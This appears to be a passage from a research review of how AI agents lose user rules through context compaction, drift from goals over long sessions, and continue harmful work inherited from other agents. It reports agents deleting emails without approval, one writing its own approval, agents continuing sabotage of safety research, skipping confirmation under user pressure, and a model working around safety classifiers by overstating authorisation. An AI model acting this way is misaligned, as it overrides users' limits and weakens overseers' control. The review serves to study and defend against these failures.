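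Better prompt wording does not solve the problem, though. Pi's prompt has a section headed "Constraints & Preferences", and the prompt that Salle and colleagues used asks for constraints that should persist, but models dropped rules with both prompts. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on the information required to continue the task. A model can continue without the rules, although they are required to do the task correctly.

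The history also gives more weight to the goal than to prohibitions. In an email session, every search, list of candidates and progress report reflects the aim of clearing the inbox. A prohibition on deletion that the agent obeys adds almost nothing to the history beyond the user's one message. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that model-written summaries tend to overemphasise whatever the history repeats, whether or not it matters for the next step. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept a rule more often when they repeated it at more points in the history, with most of the gain in the first ten repetitions.

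Many standing instructions are also exceptions to a broader task, as in "clean up my inbox, but delete nothing until I confirm". *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) lists exceptions to general rules among the details that summaries discard first, along with exact numbers and fine distinctions. But models can preserve details they need for the current task. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents that analyse data and rewrite a working memory as they go. On one set of tasks, most models kept 92 to 100 per cent of their computed values through each rewrite.

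An agent can recover lost progress more easily than a lost rule. A coding agent that forgets which function it was editing can open the file and check, but a rule that the user typed into the chat may not be recorded anywhere else.

A summary can also change the task, because it is new text rather than an extract. *Wait...what was I doing?* warns that the rewriting can alter which questions seem settled and how cautious the agent should be. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, for example, the user had asked the agent to suggest deletions and wait for approval. The summary left out the need for approval and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, which the user had not told the agent to do.

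### Unauthorised deletions in a simulated inbox

Wang and colleagues designed this experiment as a controlled version of the Yue incident. They filled a simulated mailbox with 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens in all. The agent ran on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and had tools to list, read and delete emails. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, but added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent could use the deletion tool without separate approval. The harness compacted the history once, at 100,000 tokens, using Pi's prompt.

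A script played the user, sending messages such as "Keep going" before and after compaction and never authorising a deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted at least one email afterwards in 30 of them.

The summary contained the rule in 25 sessions, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were ones where it did not. These figures give the following comparison:

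| Summary | Sessions | Sessions with a deletion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained the rule | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| Lacked the rule | 75 | 28 | 37% |

Deletions were more than four times as common in sessions whose summaries omitted the rule, but this comparison rests on only 20 summaries. Wang and colleagues ran the agent up to compaction 20 times and continued each checkpoint with five different phrases, so the 25 sessions that kept the rule come from five summaries and the other 75 from 15. One unusual summary could shift either percentage considerably. No deletions occurred before compaction, but 20 separate runs can rule out only a deletion rate above about 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

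When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, using the same summaries and mailboxes, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, so the missing rule was not the only cause. In one session, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same step, and eventually deleted eight emails. The summary still contained the altered description of the task, which may have contributed.

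Even so, the experiment shows that Yue's explanation of her incident is plausible. With the same mailbox and the same kind of user prompting, the same model waited before compaction and often did not afterwards.

### How length, position and type affect retention

Wang and colleagues measured retention, the share of standing instructions still present after compaction. They inserted 15 rules into long histories, 50 each from chatbot conversations, tool-using agents and research agents. Most histories were about 100,000 tokens long. GPT-5.4 judged whether each rule was still in the compacted text. A person who labelled 50 of the same cases reached the same result every time.

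On average, 17 per cent of the rules survived compaction, but the systems differed widely. In the full results, the mean was about 6 per cent for the six default methods, two of which do not write summaries, and about 50 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model in the test. GPT-5.4-mini's results also varied widely. With Pi's prompt, it kept 98 per cent of the rules in research sessions but only 6.7 per cent in chatbot conversations. With Anthropic's prompt, the figures were 26 and 28 per cent, so neither prompt was consistently better.

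Retention fell as histories grew longer, from about 90 per cent at 10,000 tokens in the sessions of tool-using agents. The summaries hardly grew, so each part of a longer history had far less room. Those that gpt-oss-120b wrote with Pi's prompt averaged 533 tokens for a history of 10,000 tokens and 631 for one of 100,000. Summarisers may also process long histories poorly. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that a model asked to summarise 96,000 tokens attends poorly to the whole and writes short, inconsistent summaries.

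The position of the rule mattered almost as much. The table gives retention for gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt in the tool-using sessions.

| Position of the rule | History of 50,000 tokens | History of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle | 70% | 57% |
| Last user message before compaction | 81% | 80% |

Wang and colleagues think the model attends more to text near the summary request, which comes at the end of the history. Halving the history helped early rules most and barely affected late ones, which fits this explanation. This is a problem in ordinary use because people tend to set out their rules in the first message.

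No type of rule survived compaction reliably. Preferences, such as using metric units, survived most often, reaching 36 per cent with the strongest open-weight summariser. Rules about how to work, such as searching the web before answering, generally survived least often. Adding "This is an important constraint" to a rule raised retention from 24 to 38 per cent for the summariser in the table, but also stating that the rule applied for the rest of the session did not raise it further.

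Wang and colleagues then tested behaviour with six of the rules, letting the model write a reply or call a tool freely. It complied in 73 per cent of cases when it had the full history with the rule in it, 32 per cent after compaction, and 28 per cent when the history had never contained the rule. Compaction left the model behaving almost as if the user had never stated a rule. (The 73 per cent also means that the model sometimes ignored a rule it could still read.)

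### Seven models asked to break a rule

In Chen's experiment, the user directly asked the agent to take a forbidden action. In a typical scenario, the agent first received a company rule against emailing anyone outside the organisation. It then worked through a series of harmless tasks, and finally the user asked it to email an outside lawyer. Code, not another model, checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect. Seven models attempted nine such scenarios three times each under each of seven conditions, giving 189 episodes per condition and 1,323 in all.

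No model broke a rule while the full history was in its context. After a single compaction, models took a forbidden action in 30 per cent of runs. The rate differed by model: 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 41 for GPT-5.4-mini, 30 for Qwen3.6-27B, 19 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. When Chen never stated a rule, models took the action 47 per cent of the time, so 30 per cent is a large part of the possible effect. A larger experiment, with five of the models and 1,080 episodes, found that compaction raised the violation rate by 37 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 31 to 43).

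DeepSeek broke rules in 59 per cent of episodes after compaction, compared with 37 per cent when it had never received the rules. Chen infers that omitting a rule from a summary can be worse than never giving it, because the summary makes the pending task look normal. The percentages correspond to about 16 and 10 episodes out of 27, so the evidence for this idea is weak.

The evidence that the missing rule causes the violations is stronger. In the five-model test, agents broke no rules in the 90 compacted contexts that kept the rule, but did so in 38 per cent of the 315 that lost it. These contexts included some in which Chen had deliberately interfered with the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 per cent of runs when the summary lacked it and in none after Chen put it back by hand. It also broke no rules with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so a long session alone did not explain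 the failures, at least at that modest length.

To separate the summariser's effect from the agent's, Chen had each of three models write summaries for all three. The table gives the violation rate for each pairing over 15 runs.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

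GLM's good record came mostly from its summaries. When it worked from DeepSeek's, it broke the rule in more than half of the runs. Average violation rates varied more between summarisers, from 9 to 60 per cent, than between agents, from 29 to 55 per cent. Chen's conclusion that violations follow the summariser and not the agent is therefore slightly too strong. Still, switching to a cheaper model for summaries, as several harnesses allow, may change the agent's safety more than switching the agent itself.

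The harness also affects whether a model breaks the rule. GLM-5.1 broke it in 14 of 20 runs when LangMem, a published library for managing an agent's memory, handled its history. Chen also shows that an outsider can manipulate summaries so that they omit a rule.

### Company rules and general safety norms

Compaction increased violations of arbitrary company rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on external email, much more than violations of general safety norms. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points on the five of Chen's nine tasks that involved company rules, and by 6 points on the four that involved safety norms.

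| Forbidden action | Increase in violation rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Sending an email in a language other than English | 67 |
| Emailing someone outside the company | 62 |
| Sending a status report by email | 43 |
| Spending more than $100 | 43 |
| Deploying outside the approved region | 33 |
| Deleting data from a production database | 14 |
| Reading a secret access key | 10 |
| Revealing a customer's social security number | 0 |
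| Switching off audit logs | 0 |

Models learn in training to refuse the more obviously harmful requests, and compaction does not alter what they learned. But training does not teach them a particular company's spending limit, so an agent can lose that limit when its context is compacted. Tests that check only whether an agent still refuses plainly dangerous requests after compaction will therefore miss most of the damage. A user's rule such as "delete nothing until I tell you to" can be lost in the same way as a company's rule, since deleting old newsletters is normal and helpful once the user has agreed, and not something models are trained to refuse.

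Chen deliberately made the summaries very short. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88 to 23 per cent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 per cent. The average of 30 per cent therefore applies to aggressive compaction, and harnesses that allow longer summaries should lose fewer rules.

### Rules lost by frontier models and in real sessions

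Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on work that takes hours. In one of their tests, ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The task prompt tells the agent not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. These rules appear only in the first message. The harness replaces the whole history with a summary at each compaction, so a rule stays in the context only if the summary restates it.

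| Model | Average number of rules missing from a summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

All three models now have successors, so the results may not apply to the newest models. The three can still be usefully compared with each other because they all received the same summarising prompt. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the summaries. In most of its disagreements with a human labeller, it counted a rule as present when the person did not, so the true losses are probably slightly higher than reported.

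Salle and colleagues also studied agents directed by real people. From a collection of coding sessions called SWE-chat, they took 44 sessions with at least one compaction and identified 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81 per cent of them, or about 75 per cent when judged by a second model from another company.

Summaries dropped 6 per cent of feature requirements, which describe what to build. They dropped 36 per cent of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37 per cent of limits on what the agent may do or touch. The last two categories are small, with 39 working instructions and about as many limits, but the second judge found the same broad pattern.

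### Why one study found 17 per cent and another 81

The two averages come from different models, summaries and definitions of a rule. Wang and colleagues tested mostly small or medium-sized open-weight models, while the SWE-chat summaries came from Claude Code, a commercial coding agent. The much better result for GPT-5.4-mini in Wang and colleagues' tests suggests that the model accounts for a good part of the gap between the averages.

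Summary length probably matters too. The open-weight summarisers in the Wang experiments typically reduced 100,000 tokens to summaries of between 350 and 860 tokens, several times shorter than the one in Anthropic's example. Chen's test with different word limits shows how strongly length can affect retention.

Artificial histories also lowered the retention rate. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into unrelated sessions and built many of the histories by joining shorter ones. When they used 126 real constraints from software projects, in the sessions where agents had worked under those constraints, the four open-weight summarisers still kept only about 25 per cent on average, compared with 9 per cent of the inserted rules.

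The higher figure also includes constraints that the lower one excludes. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints were feature requirements, which are part of the task itself, whereas Wang and colleagues counted only rules that leave the main task unchanged. SWE-chat retention was about 64 per cent for working instructions and limits, the closest equivalents to those rules. The judges also followed different standards. Salle and colleagues accepted a constraint that the summary clearly implied, while Wang and colleagues required the summary to state it. For a strong model in an ordinary coding session, the better estimate is probably a loss of about one prohibition in three at a single compaction.

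### Loss over repeated compactions

Long sessions are compacted many times, and each round works from the output of the last. *Context Compaction Theory* notes that a later round can only discard more information. Once a rule is lost, it returns only if the user repeats it or the agent reads it again elsewhere.

If each round of compaction kept 81 per cent of the constraints and the rounds were independent, the share left after n rounds would be 0.81^n, or about 35 per cent after five rounds and 12 per cent after ten. The rates differ widely between types of constraint. At the rate for each type, about 73 per cent of feature requirements would remain after five rounds, compared with 11 per cent of instructions about how to work.

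Real compaction rounds are not independent, as the ProgramBench results show. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, so 69 per cent survived. Ten independent rounds at that survival rate would leave about 3 per cent, but 1.93 rules were missing at the tenth compaction, leaving 36 per cent. Part of the reason is that the average combines Claude Opus 4.6, which rarely lost a rule, with GPT-5.3-Codex, which lost nearly all of them at once. A rule included in one summary may also be easier to carry into the next, because it now appears in a short text under a clear heading.

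At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times, so the averages for later rounds come mostly from models that lose more rules. The rise over a session is therefore a poor guide to what happens within any one model. Chen's result is easier to interpret because he varied the number of rounds directly. Violations rose from zero with no compaction to 78 per cent after four rounds.

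Current software does not prevent this. At each round, OpenClaw replaces its previous summary with a new one based on that summary and the new messages. Its default mode now checks each summary for structure, pending requests and exact identifiers. If repeated attempts fail the check, it uses the best one and warns the user that older details and pending requests may be missing.

### Task scores and the missing warning sign

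Compaction did little harm to agents' work. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction trigger from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, which changed the number of compactions severalfold, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. But GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce machine-learning research, fell from about 0.60 with late compaction to 0.38 with the earliest. None of the alternatives to ordinary self-summarising improved scores reliably, and some lowered them. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43.

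Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the benchmarks' design, which gives the agent one fixed goal and lets it store its progress in files. A developer who watches only task scores would not see that compaction had removed the rules.

Some agents behave differently after compaction in ways unrelated to lost rules. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, 42 per cent of GPT-5.5's runs on one set of data tasks reached 100 or more tool calls with compaction, and none did without it. Some models kept checking results that were still in their memory. Each check may be harmless, but extra steps cost money and give an agent more chances to make a mistake.

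### Whether lost rules lead to violations in ordinary work

Salle and colleagues found that compaction often could not explain why agents broke rules. In each ProgramBench run on two of the tasks, they compared the timing of the first violation with the timing of the compactions.

| Time of the first violation | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first compaction | 10 runs | 1 run | 0 runs |
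| Later, with the rule missing from the summary | 1 run | 9 runs | 6 runs |
| Later, with the rule still in the summary | 0 runs | 0 runs | 3 runs |
| Unclear | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

Claude Opus 4.6 usually broke a rule within about the first 30 steps of a 1,400-step run, while the full task prompt was still in its context. The paper's main text makes the general claim that cheating began before the first compaction, but these counts support it only for Opus. The two GPT models mostly broke rules after a summary had dropped those rules. This does not prove that dropping the rules caused the violations, because the summaries dropped most rules nearly every time, so violations at random moments would have produced a similar table.

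A more direct test compares how often agents broke a rule after compaction when the summary had dropped it and when the summary had kept it. Agents broke dropped rules in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6 per cent) and rules that were kept in 3 of 1,040 (0.3 per cent). In the SWE-chat sessions, among constraints that became relevant again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29 per cent) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19 per cent). Agents broke dropped rules more often in both comparisons, as expected, but neither difference is statistically clear. If dropping a rule had no effect, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about a third of the time in the first comparison and 28 per cent of the time in the second.

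These results are too imprecise to show that dropping constraints is harmless. A study would need roughly 280 constraints in each group to detect a true difference between 29 and 19 per cent four times out of five, and the smaller group here had 24. The largest gap was for instructions about how to work, where agents violated 4 of 7 dropped constraints and 3 of 19 preserved ones, but this is weak evidence because the gap was picked out from several small categories.

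Salle and colleagues also rescored their runs, giving zero to any that broke a rule. The original scores stayed roughly level regardless of the number of compactions, while the new scores fell to 0.28 below the task average in runs with 32 or more. But runs with many compactions are also long, which gives an agent more chances to break a rule even if it never forgets one.

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies gave agents different opportunities to break the rules. Chen asked for the forbidden action immediately after compaction, and Wang and colleagues told the agent to continue a task in which deletion was an obvious next step. In the SWE-chat sessions, half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. Losing a rule does harm only when the agent has a reason to do what the rule forbids, and an agent clearing out a mailbox has such a reason at almost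 every step.

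## How decisions drift over a long session

An agent can move away from its instructions even while their full text is still in its context. Researchers call this drift, although some use the word for forgetting. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two failures that a single drift score would combine. The goal can be missing from later contexts, for example because a summary omitted it, or it can still be there while the model stops connecting it to the files or emails it is handling.

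*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) notes that a model may recall a constraint correctly and still fail to apply it to what it writes. Asking an agent whether it remembers its instructions is therefore a poor test of whether it will follow them.

Long sessions contain more violations than short ones even if the chance of a violation at each step stays constant. Drift means that this chance rises as the session goes on, so a tester has to compare late steps with early ones to detect it.

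### How one deviation becomes a precedent

An agent's decisions can drift because each action and its result become part of the context for the next choice. Language models tend to continue the patterns they read, which is why a user can teach them a task with a few examples. An agent's own history also serves as a set of examples. If the agent sends an email that breaks a rule and the mail service reports success, the history now contains an example of breaking the rule without trouble, which can make the agent more likely to break it again. The first violation may come from random sampling alone.

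Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability p at each step until its first violation, and with probability q at each step after that. If p is 0.1 per cent, about 18 per cent of 200-step sessions contain at least one violation, whatever the value of q. Without feedback, q equals p and the average number of violations per session is 0.2. If the first violation raises q to 20 per cent, the average rises to 3.9. Affected sessions then contain about 22 violations each on average, and stopping every session at its first violation would prevent 95 per cent of all violations.

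Each step can be small, as in this invented email session. The user has written "Suggest what to delete, but don't act until I tell you to", and the harness never compacts the history.

| Turn | The user writes | The agent's action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Start with the newsletters" | Lists 20 newsletters and suggests deleting them |
| 2 | "Looks good, keep going" | Lists 30 more and moves all 50 to a new folder, "To delete", for easier review |
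| 3 | "OK, next" | Moves 40 old receipts to the same folder without listing them |
| 4 | "Keep going" | Permanently deletes everything in the folder and puts 60 more emails in the trash |

The user never authorised a deletion. Moving emails to a folder at turn 2 was a mild and arguably helpful deviation. But the command worked and the user did not object, so by turn 3 moving emails looks like normal practice in the history. Each action differs only a little from the one before, but the last one plainly violates the instruction.

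Agents do not always behave this way. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, the user sent similar vague encouragement, but the agent deleted nothing before compaction.

### A stock-trading test of goal drift

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) reports the first systematic measurement of goal drift over long sessions. A model managed a portfolio at a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Its system prompt told it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. In each simulated trading quarter, the model read market data and bought or sold stocks. News articles and emails from staff and investors pushed it towards the opposite goal without directly telling it to change. Once the model had drifted, it also received articles praising the new strategy.

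The score compares each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure. Let φ be the money the agent invests in stocks that fit its goal, divided by all the money it could invest. Then

drift = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_test)

If the agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with 20 random seeds each.

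All four drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt also called this the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other objective.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions, and the explicit prompt was not enough to prevent drift. Drift grew with the length of the temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for its purchases never rose above zero in 240 runs, even after a phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens.

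Across the models, agents drifted more by failing to act than by acting. They were more likely to keep high-emission stocks they already held than to buy new ones. Such failures are hard to notice in a log because they leave no suspicious command.

### Evidence that agents copy their own history

Arike and colleagues tested whether distance from the instruction was enough to explain why longer phases caused more drift. They replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so length alone explained little.

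Arike and colleagues then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. An agent that copied the strings could not call its tools and would receive the maximum drift score. Scores rose with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted most in the earlier tests generally did worst. This supports pattern-matching as a cause of drift, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence "only suggestive". Copying random strings may also differ from copying a bad decision that looks plausible.

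A third test, closer to ordinary use, swapped histories between the strongest and weakest models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made off-goal purchases for the first time when it continued one written by GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences were too small to be statistically clear, and a large gap between the models remained in both cases.

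If agents copy their past decisions, good early decisions can also keep them from drifting. An agent that buys the right stocks in its first few quarters has correct decisions to copy, which may be why pressure alone had so little effect under the explicit prompt. The danger is greatest when an agent has to stop what it has been doing, for example when a user withdraws a permission given an hour earlier.

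### Newer models that inherit drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-trading test with newer models in March 2026. They compared GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and two versions each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one standard and one that reasons before answering ("thinking"). Each experiment used ten seeds. Their score looks at the portfolio at a single moment, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero:

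drift_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_goal − B_other) / B_total

B_goal is the money in stocks that fit the goal, B_other is the money in stocks that do not, and B_total is the whole budget. A fully correct portfolio scores 0, an even split scores 0.5, and a fully wrong one scores 1.

Under the original pressure, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at zero drift for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then took a 30-step history in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too, generally moving further from the goal. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to restore the portfolio. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the goal consistently.

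GPT-5.1 had the best record overall. When the models inherited a history with a 32-step temporary goal, it was the only one that consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. The others mostly put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the old ones. Unclear instructions can cause some of the drift. GPT-5-mini, for instance, drifted in the pressure test only when the prompt did not explicitly say that existing holdings counted towards the budget.

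An agent's own correct history can mislead it as well. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the thinking version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models switched to it. An operator who changes a standing instruction partway through a session therefore cannot assume the agent will act on the change.

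These results do not show how often inherited drift would occur elsewhere. The pressure test used a single GPT-4o-mini history, so the ten seeds varied the continuation but not the bad example. In a second simulation, with five seeds, agents were told to put insured patients first in an emergency-room queue despite pressure to treat the sickest first. After inheriting a drifted history under the same kind of pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task may have reduced drift, but the models' own values could also have affected the result. The score measures departure from the instruction, but many people would prefer that the sickest patients be treated first.

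### Prohibitions that weaken while requirements hold

Some rules may also weaken without pressure or a bad inherited history. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models in 4,416 trials of a simulated debugging session. At turn 2, the agent read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as not using bullet points. The user then kept asking the agent to continue until requesting a detailed report at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25. Most combinations of model, turn and condition had 30 trials, and code checked each report against the rules.

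The table shows the percentage of reports that followed selected rules when the researcher added no extra tools to the context.

| Model and rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3: include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3: no bullet points | 73 | 53 | 33 | 20 |
| Mistral Large 3: no code blocks | 100 | 93 | 77 | 53 |
| Mistral Large 3: no first person | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
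| Qwen 3.5: no bullet points | 60 | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5: end with a fixed tag | 47 | 23 | 40 | 33 |
| Gemma 4 31B: no bullet points | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The much-cited fall from 73 to 33 per cent concerns one rule in one model. Models followed most of the other prohibitions well, and Qwen often broke a requirement from the start. Gemma 4 broke a rule in only two of its 363 trials. Gamage recorded results for individual rules over time in only four models, so the evidence for a difference between prohibitions and requirements comes from those four. The bullet-point rule was also both a prohibition and a requirement, since the policy file told agents to use numbered lists only.

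Gamage favours the explanation that the policy file receives less of the model's attention as text accumulates. In another condition, 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools added about 10,000 tokens to the context, and many models broke more rules. Length alone does not account for the increase in the two models that were also given neutral descriptions of similar length. The neutral text explained none of the increase for Llama 3.3 70B and 38 per cent of it for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nobody measured attention directly in either case, and neither model was among the four with detailed results.

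The rival explanation is self-reinforcement. An agent that includes the incident number in every reply fills its history with examples of doing so. Avoiding bullet points leaves no comparable examples, and a single lapse adds an example of the forbidden behaviour. Gamage concedes that the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Replacing the agent's earlier replies with perfect ones could separate them, because it would remove the bad examples without changing the distance from the policy file. Until someone runs that test, self-reinforcement deserves at least equal weight, since it fits the results of the stock-trading tests with swapped histories.

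It is unknown whether the result extends to dangerous actions, because all eight rules concerned formatting. A user's rule about waiting for approval is as specific to one session as a formatting rule, but a model may treat deleting an email as a more serious decision than adding a bullet point.

Other tests of rule-following provide limited evidence about drift. *StateWise* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, followed 89 per cent of the active constraints at the first turn of a conversation and 65 per cent at the eighth. In *ComplexIF* (2026), the best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4 per cent of the tasks that code could check. Many of those constraints, such as placing a keyword at an exact position, are hard to satisfy even once, so the low score is not in itself evidence of drift.

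### Continuing another agent's harmful work

Later in 2026, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues) applied the inherited-history test to more harmful actions. Its 20 scenarios involved tasks such as software releases, refunds and medical privacy. Each model received a normal task, a direct malicious request, and an unfinished history in which another agent was already carrying out that request. The history ended with a harmful tool call that had not yet run, and the only new message was "Continue". The table shows how often each model then took the prohibited action.

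| Model | Normal task | Direct request | Inherited history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The last column is best compared with the direct requests, which had the same aim but no work already begun. It does not measure drift from an innocent task, because the inherited history included the malicious request. GLM-5.3 refused or failed to carry out most direct requests, but completed more than half when they appeared as work in progress. A model offered by a third party as GPT-5.5 showed a similar pattern, with harm in 4 of 19 direct requests and 10 of 19 inherited histories. For that model, however, Wu and colleagues had to present the pending call as ordinary text.

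Whether the history contains a complete tool call seems to matter more than how much bad history there is. When Wu and colleagues cut the histories short, GLM-5.3-flash caused harm in 6 of the 22 cases that still contained a complete tool call at the cut, and in none of the 38 that broke off in reasoning or ordinary text. This finding is tentative because they did not vary the type of cut independently of its position. They also ran each scenario only once per condition, and a modified Qwen model with weakened refusals wrote all the histories.

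Anthropic's models did much better in a different test. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes agents that continued histories in which another model had begun to sabotage a research project. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7. None of the four started sabotage spontaneously. The rates may be lower because the models were stronger, because the behaviour in the histories was more obviously wrong, or both. All four could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, so they might behave differently in deployment.

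### Permissions that spread to riskier tasks

An agent that resists obvious sabotage may still apply a reasonable permission too broadly. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), users told agents to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, and the agents recorded this preference in notes for later sessions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 started a fresh session with those notes, they took unsafe actions in 35 to 81 per cent of episodes involving high-stakes tasks. Without the notes, the rates were close to zero. Opus 4.7 never continued sabotage in AISI's test, yet here it often acted on a harmless permission that did not cover the new task. Starting a new session does not remove the precedent if the agent reads the notes again.

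Pressure from a user can also lead an agent to skip required confirmation. *Concordat* (2026) tested customer-service agents that had to obtain a clear yes before changing a booking. With cooperative customers, an ordinary agent running on Anthropic's Haiku model never broke the rule in 50 tasks. When customers pushed back with messages such as "just do it and stop asking", it made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks of the first run.

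Eight of those 13 tasks still received full marks because the booking database ended in the expected state. Outcome scores can miss drift, just as they miss rules lost in compaction. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) therefore looks for cases in which an agent completes its task but an earlier safety constraint no longer governs its actions.

### Whether better models solve the problem

Better models clearly drift less in the first experiment. The explicit goals and repeated pressure that made GPT-4o-mini drift had almost no effect on its successors. Arike and colleagues had warned against using their simulation to compare future models, because it was too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A score of zero in that simulation is now weak evidence of how an agent would behave in harder work.

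Later models also show some improvement in real use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, the model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints. Internal monitoring still caught rare cases of it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and related cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. The figure covers only what the monitors caught and does not show whether the risk rises during a session.

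Inherited context remains the weaker point, but how much it matters depends on how often agents acquire a bad history. The chance of harm from inherited context is roughly the chance of a bad history multiplied by the chance that the model continues it, and the experiments measure only the second. Wu and colleagues saw almost no harm in normal tasks, but 20 runs per model are too few to estimate how often a bad history arises.

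The simulations also differ from deployed work in ways that could make them overstate or understate drift. The trading agents faced two opposed goals and constant pressure, while most users give one goal and little argument. But a real task can run to millions of tokens and offer many ambiguous choices, and a small deviation may look reasonable where an openly harmful history would not. Not every violation that occurs with the rule still in context is drift, either. Claude Opus 4.6's violations in Salle and colleagues' programming test mostly came too early for a gradual process to have had much effect.

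Replaying real failures would give better evidence than another artificial history. Researchers could restart the same model from just after a mistake it made in a real session, once with the mistake left in the history and once with it corrected, and compare its next actions. Wu and colleagues propose capturing natural failures and replaying them with the same model, but have not yet done so.

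## Why actions take effect before anyone can intervene

A wrong decision does harm once it changes the outside world. In an agent loop with no added controls, this usually happens within seconds of the decision, before a person can notice and respond. A typed "stop" may arrive too late or have no effect, and people who have to approve every step soon approve almost everything. Controls outside the model are more dependable, but they cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email that someone has already read.

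### Seconds for the agent, minutes for a person

In a bare loop, the harness runs a tool call as soon as the model has written it. The time from decision to commit point, T_commit, is then only the time the command needs to reach the mail service or database and take effect. Meanwhile a person has to notice the action, understand what it will do, decide to stop it and get a command to something that can. Call the total T_person. A person can prevent the action only if

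T_person < T_commit

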